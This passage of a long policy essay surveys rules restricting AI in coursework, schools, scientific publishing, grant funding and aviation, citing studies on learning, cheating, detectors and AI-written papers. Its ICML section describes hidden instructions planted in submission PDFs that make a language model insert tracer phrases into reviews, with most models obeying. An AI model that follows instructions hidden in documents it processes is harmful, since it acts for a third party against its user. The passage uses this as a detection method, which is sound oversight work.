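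Even a staffing rule protects a paid position more reliably than the work itself. The ILA contract encourages software that steadies the load, warns of obstacles and guides the container into place. An operator with these aids still controls the crane but may have less to decide as they improve. Television writers could similarly keep their jobs while AI produces most of the drafts. Neither contract limits this kind of change, and both expire in 2030.

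## Coursework: schools and universities that restrict generative AI

A teacher sets an essay because students learn by reading, planning and rewriting, and because the mark shows other people what a student can do. Hardly anybody needs the essay itself, whereas a studio buys a script to film it. A chatbot can improve the essay but defeat both of the teacher's purposes, because the student skips the work that teaches and the mark reflects the chatbot's ability. As with drugs in sport, the tool may harm its users as well as their rivals, so schools and universities have a reason to restrict it even if every student wants it.

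### An experiment in Turkish mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about 50 classes in the ninth to eleventh grades took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised mathematics problems with only their usual materials, such as the textbook. A second could also use GPT Base, an interface much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, a version that drew on advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All three then took a test without AI.

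KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those who worked alone, but scored 17 percent lower on the test. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more, but did no better or worse on the test than those who worked alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

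The experiment covered one school, one subject and a few hours of practice, with a model that is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics and so would mislead students less often, but a student who copies a correct answer still hasn't worked it out. GPT Tutor greatly improved students' results in practice but not on the test, which makes the finding less encouraging than it first appears.

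Adults show a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. On average, those with AI scored lower on a quiz. But those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who let it write or debug their code did far worse. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

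### From bans to compulsory use

University rules in 2026 range from complete bans to assignments that require AI. Many fall in between, such as rules that let students ask a chatbot to explain a concept but not hand in text it has written. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor that some teachers allow AI throughout a course, even in exams, while others forbid it entirely. So a student taking four courses may have to follow four different rules.

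Universities are also supplying AI tools. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom. The poll found that 38 percent had AI tools from their institution, up from 9 percent two years earlier. Just over a third said their institution encouraged them to use AI, and about as many said it did not.

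Some school districts now restrict generative AI. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most are 13. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It applies to all software in which pupils themselves use generative AI, with exceptions for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, for multilingual learners, and for career programmes such as computer science. High schools may run five approved pilots for at most 50,000 students, and some of these limit use to 15 or 20 minutes a week. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel pupils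 in crisis, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*.

The same day, Los Angeles officials disclosed a moratorium on generative AI for students of all ages during the 2026–27 school year. Blume reports that it applies only to district-owned devices and does not bar teachers from using AI (*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, 2026). The district has no rule yet for students' own devices, although it can track activity on them while students are logged into a district account. Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, and members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting. Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive.

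Both districts had banned ChatGPT before, in the winter of 2022–23. New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May 2023, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The new restrictions have more support. In March 2026, New York proposed guidelines that would have left most decisions about students' use to individual teachers, then shelved them after parents protested. Parents will probably oppose any attempt by the districts to relax the rules next year.

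A school can use software to block AI on its own laptops but not on the phone a child uses at home. About 84 percent of US high-school students used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025, according to a College Board figure in Brief AI's *College Board* (2026). But a large district has some power over the companies that supply it. Some experts told Education Week (2026) that restrictions can push these companies to remove the most troublesome features. New York also plans to review all its classroom software and bar products that are not essential to learning.

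### What students admit to

Stephenson and Armstrong report a poll in which 94 percent of students had used AI to help prepare assessed work. Much of this use breaks no rule. The table compares what students had done with what they considered acceptable.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
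| Generating text, then editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

The last row is the closest to what most people would call cheating. The share of students who had done it rose from 3 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025. Some of these students may not have broken a rule, because some assignments now require AI. Students outside this group may have broken one without including any AI text, for example by using AI summaries in a course that forbids them.

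In spring 2024, Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 US research universities about cheating with AI, using an indirect method like those in the doping surveys. At least 9 percent of those who used AI had cheated with it, which is about 6 percent of all respondents. The figure was 26 percent among daily users and 7 percent among monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that frequent use might lead to cheating, or that people inclined to cheat might use AI more often. Students who did not realise they were breaking a rule would not have counted themselves as cheating, and AI has improved greatly since the survey.

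In a September 2026 survey of 1,003 American college students, 8 percent said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, while 50 percent thought their peers did (Dartmouth, 2026). For using AI to find answers to problem sets, the figures were 11 and 49 percent. The gap suggests that students understate their own cheating, overestimate other people's, or both. But both answers can also be true, because if two students in a class of 30 paste in AI text, the other 28 may correctly say that their peers do.

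Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells software for checking essays, found at least some AI writing in half of the student work it assessed. This figure does not depend on students' honesty, but it includes writing that the rules allowed. The share of students who have broken the rules is therefore probably above a tenth, but nobody knows by how much.

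Bans seem to influence fewer students than they used to. In the UK poll, the share who said their institution's ban or discouragement made them less likely to use AI fell from 31 to 21 percent in a year, though part of the fall may reflect institutions dropping their bans. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, a study of a selective US college, Contractor and Reyes (2025) concluded that rules can change how students use AI. They also warned that the rules could affect some groups of students more than others if compliance is uneven.

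### What a detector's score is worth

An AI-text detector scores how closely a text resembles the output of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some early detectors measured how predictable each word was, because language models tend to choose likely words. Newer ones learn from examples. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the detector company Pangram Labs, describe training a neural network on texts by people and by AI. Whenever the network misclassifies a human text as AI-written, the developers have a language model write a text of similar length on the same subject, then train the network on such pairs. Users can choose the score at which a detector flags a text. As in chess, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cheats.

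The best detectors now make few mistakes with text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors and found that only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, two other commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. According to Chicago Booth, the test's roughly 2,000 human passages came from blogs, news articles, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, and included no student essays.

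*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closer to coursework. It tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, and the detectors wrongly labelled very few of them as AI. Also counting essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing raised the false-alarm rate. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two detectors made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but that is too few texts to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 percent.

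Detectors do much worse when people and AI both work on a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on the abstracts of academic papers. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. The detectors caught fewer than 4 percent of AI-rewritten abstracts that had then been run through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI writing. A flag on a lightly edited text is correct if the course bans all use of AI, but a false alarm if the course allows AI to correct students' grammar.

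Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays for a course that forbids AI writing. Some have AI write the essay anyway, and half of those students disguise it. A detector flags 98 percent of undisguised AI essays, 4 percent of disguised ones and 1 percent of essays written without AI. The last row of the table adds 200 honest students who use AI to correct their grammar, as the rules allow, on the assumption that the detector flags 40 percent of them.

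| | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students cheat | 51 | 9 | 85% |
| 20 students cheat | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 cheat, 200 others correct their grammar with AI | 51 | 87 | 37% |

The detector is equally accurate in the first two rows, but a flag is much weaker evidence of cheating when few students cheat. In the first and third rows, 49 of the 100 cheats go undetected. At a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent per essay, an honest student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because a detector that misreads a student's style once may do so repeatedly.

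In a plagiarism case, a teacher can put the copied source next to the essay, but a chatbot's text has no such source. Chirikov says that proving AI use can take teachers a lot of time. A detector's score may be a good reason to ask for earlier drafts or question the student, much as chess investigators look for a phone when a player's moves are suspicious. A university that punishes students for the score alone will punish some who did nothing wrong. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, several of the UK students said they worried about false accusations, and one avoided certain words in essays in case they looked like AI.

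### Moving assessment into the exam room

When students write under supervision, nobody has to guess who wrote the text. Brief AI reports that Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to supervise every in-person exam. Students there had taken exams unsupervised under an honour code since 1893. In the UK poll, 65 percent of students agreed that their institution had changed its assessments a lot in response to AI. Stephenson and Armstrong explain that some universities had kept take-home exams introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that AI may have pushed more of them back to traditional exams.

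Supervision takes staff time, and the amount depends on the format. In a course of 200 students, a three-hour handwritten exam with four supervisors takes 12 hours of staff time, plus marking. An oral exam of 20 minutes per student takes 67 hours with one examiner and 133 with two. An examiner who grades on the spot has no marking to do afterward, but has to prepare many different questions, because students who go first can tell the others what to expect. Locked-down computers, which prevent students from opening other programs, spare teachers from reading bad handwriting, but a supervisor still has to be in the room because a student could consult a phone.

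Chirikov warns that supervised exams test only a narrow range of skills. A three-hour exam can't test whether a student can research a topic for six weeks, abandon a bad idea or rewrite a long program. One compromise is to keep the long assignment and question each student about it for ten minutes, which would take about 33 hours for a class of 200. This checks whether students understand what they handed in, but a student who has carefully studied an essay written by AI could still pass.

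Another approach is to let students use AI freely for assignments but base most of the grade on an exam without it. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested this in 2026, according to Yao. Chess players can similarly use engines to prepare but not during games. Dickinson and Marshall (2026) also conclude in *Trained to stop learning* that the design of assessments, rather than policy on AI, determines whether students use AI to learn or just to produce work.

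Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no effective limit on AI. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among people who had not reached elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. Among newer programmers who had reached the leading university contest, those whose practice showed a larger shift towards AI use tended to be on teams that scored higher there, although this link could be due to chance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also forbid AI, admit people who learn from AI and exclude those who let it do the work.

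This supports supervised exams as a way of measuring skill, but such exams may not protect learning. The Turkish students also took a test without AI after practising, and the group that had practised with GPT Base still learned less.

### Pressure on a student who follows the rules

Grading on a curve makes students compete for grades. Suppose the best 20 essays in a class of 100 receive an A, and an honest student would come 15th if nobody used AI. If ten weaker classmates use AI and overtake this student, the student drops to 25th and loses the A. The student could regain the place by using AI too. If everyone uses it, the whole class learns less, and the rankings are much the same as they would have been without AI.

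When teachers grade against a fixed standard, students who use AI do not directly stop classmates from getting an A, but they do make an A less valuable. Chirikov says that grades across a whole course may rise above what the students actually know, making it harder for employers and graduate schools to recognise good work.

Many students feel competitive pressure to use AI. In Dartmouth's national survey, 70 percent said that AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39 percent felt they had to use it because their peers did. At Dartmouth itself, 40 percent of current undergraduates felt this, compared with 14 percent of incoming students. The UK survey instead asked what made students more likely to use AI, and only 14 percent chose other students' use. Saving time and improving the quality of their work were much more common reasons.

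Beliefs about classmates can add to the pressure, as beliefs about rivals can in sport. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, report that students see far more misuse among their peers than they admit to in their own work, and Dartmouth recommends that universities publish what students report. This could reassure honest students, but the reassurance would be false if students are hiding their own misuse.

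The job market adds to the pressure to use AI. In the UK poll, 68 percent of students thought using generative AI well was essential to thrive in today's world, but only 48 percent felt their teachers were helping them develop AI skills for their careers. A student who obeys a course's AI ban may therefore expect to lose out to classmates with better grades, and later to job applicants with more experience of the tools.

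### The case against bans

A ban that a university cannot enforce takes generative AI only from the students who obey it. They lose marks to classmates who cheat, and they lose a source of help when no teacher is available. Chirikov points out that some students ask chatbots questions they would be uncomfortable asking their teachers. In the 2024 survey, female students, students from poorer families and those from underrepresented racial groups already used AI less than others. If AI is banned from classrooms, richer students can still pay for the best systems at home, while poorer students may reach the job market with little experience of AI.

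The Turkish experiment is the best reply to much of this argument. Students with the ordinary chatbot got more answers right but learned less, so banning it would have helped them. Banning the tutor would not have lowered test scores. Students may also be poor judges of whether AI is helping them. In a study of medical students that Stephenson and Armstrong describe, those who diagnosed cases with AI but without feedback from lecturers scored lowest and were the most confident. Even Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, found in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that chatbots can lead to overdependence and weaker memory.

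A ban in class does not necessarily prevent students from learning AI skills. In Dartmouth's survey, 79 percent of American college students said they had mostly developed these skills on their own. That is harder for students who cannot afford good tools, and a university could help them by providing access and lessons outside the courses that ban AI.

The reply is strongest for young children, who are still learning to read, write and calculate and won't apply for jobs for years. New York's moratorium ends with the eighth grade, just before marks begin to count for college admission, so it mostly exempts the students under the most competitive pressure. The reply is weaker for a university student who wants a difficult idea explained, because the Turkish experiment did not test university students or long-term use. New York has promised to report on the moratorium's effects, but the restriction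 began in every school at once, so the city will have few similar pupils who kept using AI in class to compare with the rest.

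## Scientific publishing: limits on AI in papers, reviews and grant applications

Language models can shorten the work of both writing and reviewing papers. A journal cannot watch researchers during the months they spend on a paper, as a university can when students write in a supervised room. Researchers also have strong reasons to write quickly, because the committees that award jobs, promotions and grants care a lot about how many papers a candidate has published and where. Journals choose papers through peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and advise the editor. Reviewing is usually unpaid and anonymous, so a reviewer can spend a day away from their own work on a careful report and get almost nothing in return.

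Suppose 100 researchers compete for ten jobs. Each writes two papers a year, and every paper needs three reviews, so if they share the reviewing equally, each writes six reviews a year. A researcher who uses AI to produce a third paper gains an advantage over the other 99. If everyone does the same, each has nine reviews to write and nobody has a better chance of getting a job than before, though the extra papers may contain useful discoveries.

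Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026) describes surging submissions and a shrinking pool of reviewers. In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw (2026) reports that the journal *Learning, Media and Technology* expects more than 2,000 submissions this year. Belshaw objects that, in their remedies, the journal's editors blame individual authors for a "publish-or-perish" system those authors did not create.

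### From a ban to disclosure

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the *Science* family of journals banned AI-generated text, figures and images from its papers. It classed a breach as scientific misconduct, like altering an image (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*). In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, editor-in-chief Thorp (2023) accepted machines as tools but argued on principle that the final product must come from "the wonderful computer in our heads".

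*Science*'s ban on AI-generated text allowed exceptions with an editor's explicit permission, according to the wording in Vinson and Kmec's *AI in Publishing*. Still, Purdy found in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* that *Science* was the only publication in the study to forbid such text. The others agreed that AI could not be an author but let authors use text it generated.

*Science* dropped its ban on 16 November 2023. Authors could now use AI to help write a paper if they disclosed this in the cover letter and acknowledgements and supplied the full prompt and the tool's version, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Reviewers still could not use AI, because doing so might breach the manuscript's confidentiality.

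The editors explained that they had been waiting to see which uses the scientific community would accept, and that several editors' organisations had since changed their policies. They did not say that they had found the ban impossible to enforce. Their explanation is plausible, because *Science* kept other restrictions that were also hard to police, such as the one on reviewers. But Thorp's argument about the human mind applied just as well in November as it had in January, and the new policy did not address it.

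A disclosure rule is also no easier to enforce than a ban, since an editor who cannot detect AI text cannot tell when an author has failed to disclose it. But it is less restrictive for honest authors, who can use the tool as long as they report it. *Science* was also competing for papers with journals that allowed AI. It therefore seems to have reversed its ban more to match other journals than because enforcement had failed, although a ban that worked would have been easier to defend.

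Most large publishers now permit generative AI if authors disclose it, the position that *Science* adopted in late 2023. A guide that the MIT Communication Lab (2023) updated in November 2026 lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, PLOS and several others with this policy. *Science* has since stopped asking authors to declare AI that only corrects or clarifies their language. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* lets authors use AI to summarise literature, identify gaps in research and generate ideas, but not to write sections to which they have made no real intellectual contribution. Authors must declare substantive changes to sentence structure, but not basic checks of grammar and spelling. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, calls the use of AI "ubiquitous" and asks for transparency at every stage.

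### What authors disclose

Very few authors disclose that they used AI to help write a paper. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed such help, or about 0.1 percent. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by early 2025, but they estimate that AI use was then about 40 times as common as disclosure. Some of this nondisclosure is legitimate, because not every journal asks authors to declare language editing.

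He and Bu also compared journals with and without an AI policy and found that AI use had grown equally fast in both. This is weak evidence about bans, because only 27 of the 5,114 journals they studied banned AI, while 3,556 required disclosure. They also did not know when each policy took effect. Still, the comparison suggests that disclosure rules do not discourage authors from using AI, perhaps because so few expect anyone to check. Authors may also worry that reviewers will think less of their work if they disclose AI use, which gives them a reason not to.

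Editors do not always act on a suspected breach. The political scientist Kevin Munger received three papers to review in two months that seemed to be substantially AI-generated. All three journals required disclosure, but each paper's disclosure statement was missing or incomplete. The editors told Munger that he could raise the matter in his review but that they would do nothing else (Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*). Munger relied on his own sense of how AI prose reads, so he could have been wrong about some of the papers, but the editors' answer did not depend on whether he was right.

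A few journals have gone back to bans. 钟 (2026), in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行*, reports that several Chinese journals stopped accepting papers written or even polished with AI in October 2026, after receiving submissions with padded prose, broken logic and invented sources. One of them, a youth-studies journal, invited "handmade" submissions but admitted that it could not reliably detect AI use, even in papers it had already published, and said authors would bear responsibility for any problems. Such a ban may still be useful, because an editor who finds an invented source can reject the paper without arguing about how much AI help was acceptable, but it mainly restricts honest authors, much as an unenforceable ban on AI in coursework mainly restricts honest students.

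### Measuring AI use from vocabulary

Authors rarely admit to using AI, so researchers have estimated its use from changes in vocabulary. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the method used to estimate excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts contained each word, and used the trend from 2021 to 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so AI had probably edited at least 5.2 percent of that year's abstracts.

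Kobak and colleagues got a higher figure by combining words. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer words that AI tends to use was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. A separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4 points. From the average of the two, they concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. New topics can also change vocabulary, but they mostly add nouns such as "coronavirus", while the words that became unusually common in 2024 were mainly verbs and adjectives that suit any topic.

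The figure is a lower bound for two reasons. An author can use AI without ending up with any of the listed words, and some of the abstracts that AI edited would have contained one of them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for the second problem. If *p* is the share of texts expected to contain a word without AI and *q* is the share that actually do, the share that AI edited is at least

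(q − p) / (1 − p).

For example, they expected 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 to contain the word "these", but 50 percent did. The extra 17 points must come from the 67 percent of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word. Even if AI added "these" to every text it edited, it must have edited at least 17/67 of those abstracts, or about 25 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues reduced the first problem by choosing a set of words so large that nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one. In simulations, this brought the estimate within two percentage points of the true share.

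The new method, applied to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, puts AI use at 31 percent of abstracts in 2024 and 68 percent in December 2025. For the main text, the December figure is 89 percent, which includes every paper where AI helped with any part, even slightly. In random 255-word passages, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68 percent of those from discussion sections and 32 percent of those from methods sections.

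These estimates assume that human vocabulary would have continued along its earlier trend. People may since have picked up words from AI, which would make the estimates too high, or learned to avoid words known as signs of AI writing, which would make them too low. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Surveys give some support to the high estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, more than 70 percent of researchers said they used AI to help them write. Most authors who publish in biomedical journals probably already do so, and a journal that banned AI writing now would have to change their existing practice.

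### More papers, but not clearly better ones

Researchers who use AI publish more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). They counted a researcher as an AI user from the first abstract that showed statistical signs of AI, and compared the researcher's later output with that of similar non-users. Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (social sciences).

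Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this increase. A researcher having a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so the study may credit AI with a rise that was already under way. A second study, which matched AI users with researchers who had similar records in 2021, found a smaller difference of about 15 percent in 2023, according to ProMarket's *GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (2026). Even that could matter in a close competition for a permanent post, where a researcher who would have had 20 papers would have 23. Both studies cover a period before today's much more capable models, which can do more of the research as well as the writing.

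The effect on quality is harder to measure, so Kusumegi and colleagues used a preprint's later publication in a journal or conference as a rough proxy. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors can therefore no longer treat sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work, though this does not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

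References to publications that do not exist are more direct evidence of carelessness. The Next Web reports that a study in *The Lancet* checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for them. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate increased tenfold but remained below half a percent.

Bekkerman and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found, somewhat reassuringly, that most trends in vocabulary, structure and choice of topic continued after 2022 without a clear break. Papers in physics and mathematics covered as wide a range of topics as before, and papers in every field used more technical terms. But these measures cover only writing and subject matter, so a paper with a false result can do well on all of them.

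### Reviewers who promised not to use AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a different arrangement in 2026. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. After two surveys showed that its community disagreed about AI, ICML offered reviewers two policies (ICML's *LLM Policy*). Policy A banned language models completely. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to suggest strengths and weaknesses or draft an outline (Mao, *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*).

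Authors could insist on reviewers who followed Policy A. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors who did so and also reviewed for the conference had to be willing to follow Policy A themselves. This prevented them from requiring human reviews of their own papers while using AI to review other people's. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked compliance. They hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission that a language model would see but a human reader would not. It told the model to include two phrases in the review, picked at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form would usually paste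 the phrases too. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

The check identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. Someone then read each flagged review to make sure the reviewer was not simply pointing out the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at one in 10,000. The check is far more reliable than the AI-text detectors that universities use, because it relies on evidence the organisers planted and not on anyone's writing style.

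ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Authors had to nominate a reviewer for each paper they submitted, and ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because the 398 reviewers nominated for them had broken Policy A. Reviewing normally brings little reward or punishment, but here a researcher could lose a publication over a dishonest review. The rejections also penalized co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says the conference keeps the names of people who break its ethical rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

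The flagged reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, including those under Policy B, which nobody was checking for this kind of breach. If half of the reviews were under Policy A, the rate among them was about 2 percent. The true rate was probably higher, because anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer would not have been caught. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so the organisers mainly caught people who were careless as well as dishonest, and reviewers will be better prepared for it next time.

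Estimates for other conferences are much higher. AI Productivity cites an analysis estimating that 21 percent of reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were AI-generated. A Stanford group led by Weixin Liang had estimated that AI substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in reviews for four conferences held in 2023 and 2024.

These figures do not show that ICML's ban reduced AI use from a fifth of reviews to a hundredth. They come from methods based on writing style, which can detect AI prose that a reviewer has partly rewritten. The rules also differed, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A fair test would be to plant the same hidden phrases in papers reviewed under both of ICML's policies and compare how often the phrases turned up in the reviews.

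### Limits that need no detection

Some organisations have limited how much one person can submit. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, found that AI had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, including those led jointly with others (NIH, 2025).

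The same policy says the NIH will not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original ideas. If the NIH detects AI use after awarding a grant, it can suspend or end the funding and refer the case for a misconduct investigation. To enforce this rule, officials have to detect AI use and judge whether it was substantial, whereas the cap only requires them to count names.

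The cap stops extreme cases but not a general increase in applications. Suppose 10,000 researchers submit two applications each and another 20 submit 40 each, for a total of 20,800. A cap of six reduces the total to 20,120. If AI then helps each of the 10,000 submit a third application, the total rises to 30,120, although none of them has reached the cap. Maryland's sail rule for oyster boats had a similar weakness. A lower cap would reduce the volume further but would also stop some researchers from proposing good projects. But for researchers already at the cap, writing faster with AI no longer brings more chances of a grant, so their time is better spent improving their six applications.

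In 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with unmistakable signs that they did not check an AI's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. One sceptical reaction is quoted in the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. arXiv can enforce the rule against authors who leave such traces, but deleting them takes a minute. By November, arXiv had also capped the number of papers that one person can submit, according to *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026).

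### Authors who write in a second language

More than 80 percent of indexed scientific journals publish in English, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. This puts researchers who learned English as a second language at a disadvantage, because they spend longer on each paper and reviewers may mistake awkward prose for weak science. AI reduces this disadvantage. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, output on bioRxiv rose by 89 percent for AI users with Asian names at Asian institutions. The increase for users with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries was smaller on all three servers, at between 24 and 46 percent. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern is consistent with AI saving the most time for people who find English hardest.

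A ban on AI would hurt researchers who are not native English speakers the most. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers showed signs of AI in 2025, compared with 37 percent from English-speaking countries. Part of this gap may arise because native speakers are better at removing words that reveal AI use. If so, enforcement based on style would also fall more heavily on non-native speakers. Before AI, journals allowed researchers to pay professional editors, so a ban on AI editing would restore an advantage for well-funded laboratories.

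This is a strong argument for letting AI correct and translate what an author has written, but not for letting it supply the argument. It also applies only weakly to the Chinese journals that banned polishing, since most of their authors write in their first language. The finished text seldom shows where editing stopped and writing began. Those journals argue that ideas and their expression are inseparable, and many researchers do discover gaps in their reasoning only when they try to write it down. But a researcher who has worked out an argument in Korean has already done that thinking, and loses little of it when a machine translates the result.

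Equal access to good prose may not make the competition fair. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on the reputations of authors and their universities. Researchers at little-known institutions, including many whom AI has helped to write in English, would then lose some of what they had gained.

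## Laws that require a human decision-maker: airliners, insurance claims and cancer screening

Journals and funding agencies set their own rules on AI, and a researcher who dislikes one journal's policy can often submit to another. In some other fields, law or official practice requires a person to be present or to make the decision, even when a machine could do part or all of the work. Designers of automated systems say there is a *human in the loop* when a person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. Airlines must have two pilots in the cockpit, many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and in Swedish breast screening two radiologists normally read every scan. But a person can be present, or sign a form, without exercising any judgement.

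### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require at least two pilots on every airline jet and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.200 Composition of flight crew* applies the British version to flights at night or on instruments. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires airlines to have at least two pilots. On long flights, airlines carry three or four so two can stay in the cockpit while the others rest.

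Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, when the autopilot does most of the flying, while the other sleeps. Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for approval of such flights between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Arab News' *Cathay working with Airbus on single-pilot system for long-haul flights* (2021), a Reuters story, reported that Airbus hoped to start with its A350 jet in 2025. Long-haul flights could then carry two pilots, who would take turns resting, instead of the usual three or four. Airbus's head of commercial aircraft, Christian Scherer, has gone further, calling airliners with only one pilot on board "technologically feasible". AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* quotes him adding that "you might as well go to a zero-man cockpit", presumably because the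 aircraft would have to fly itself if its only pilot collapsed.

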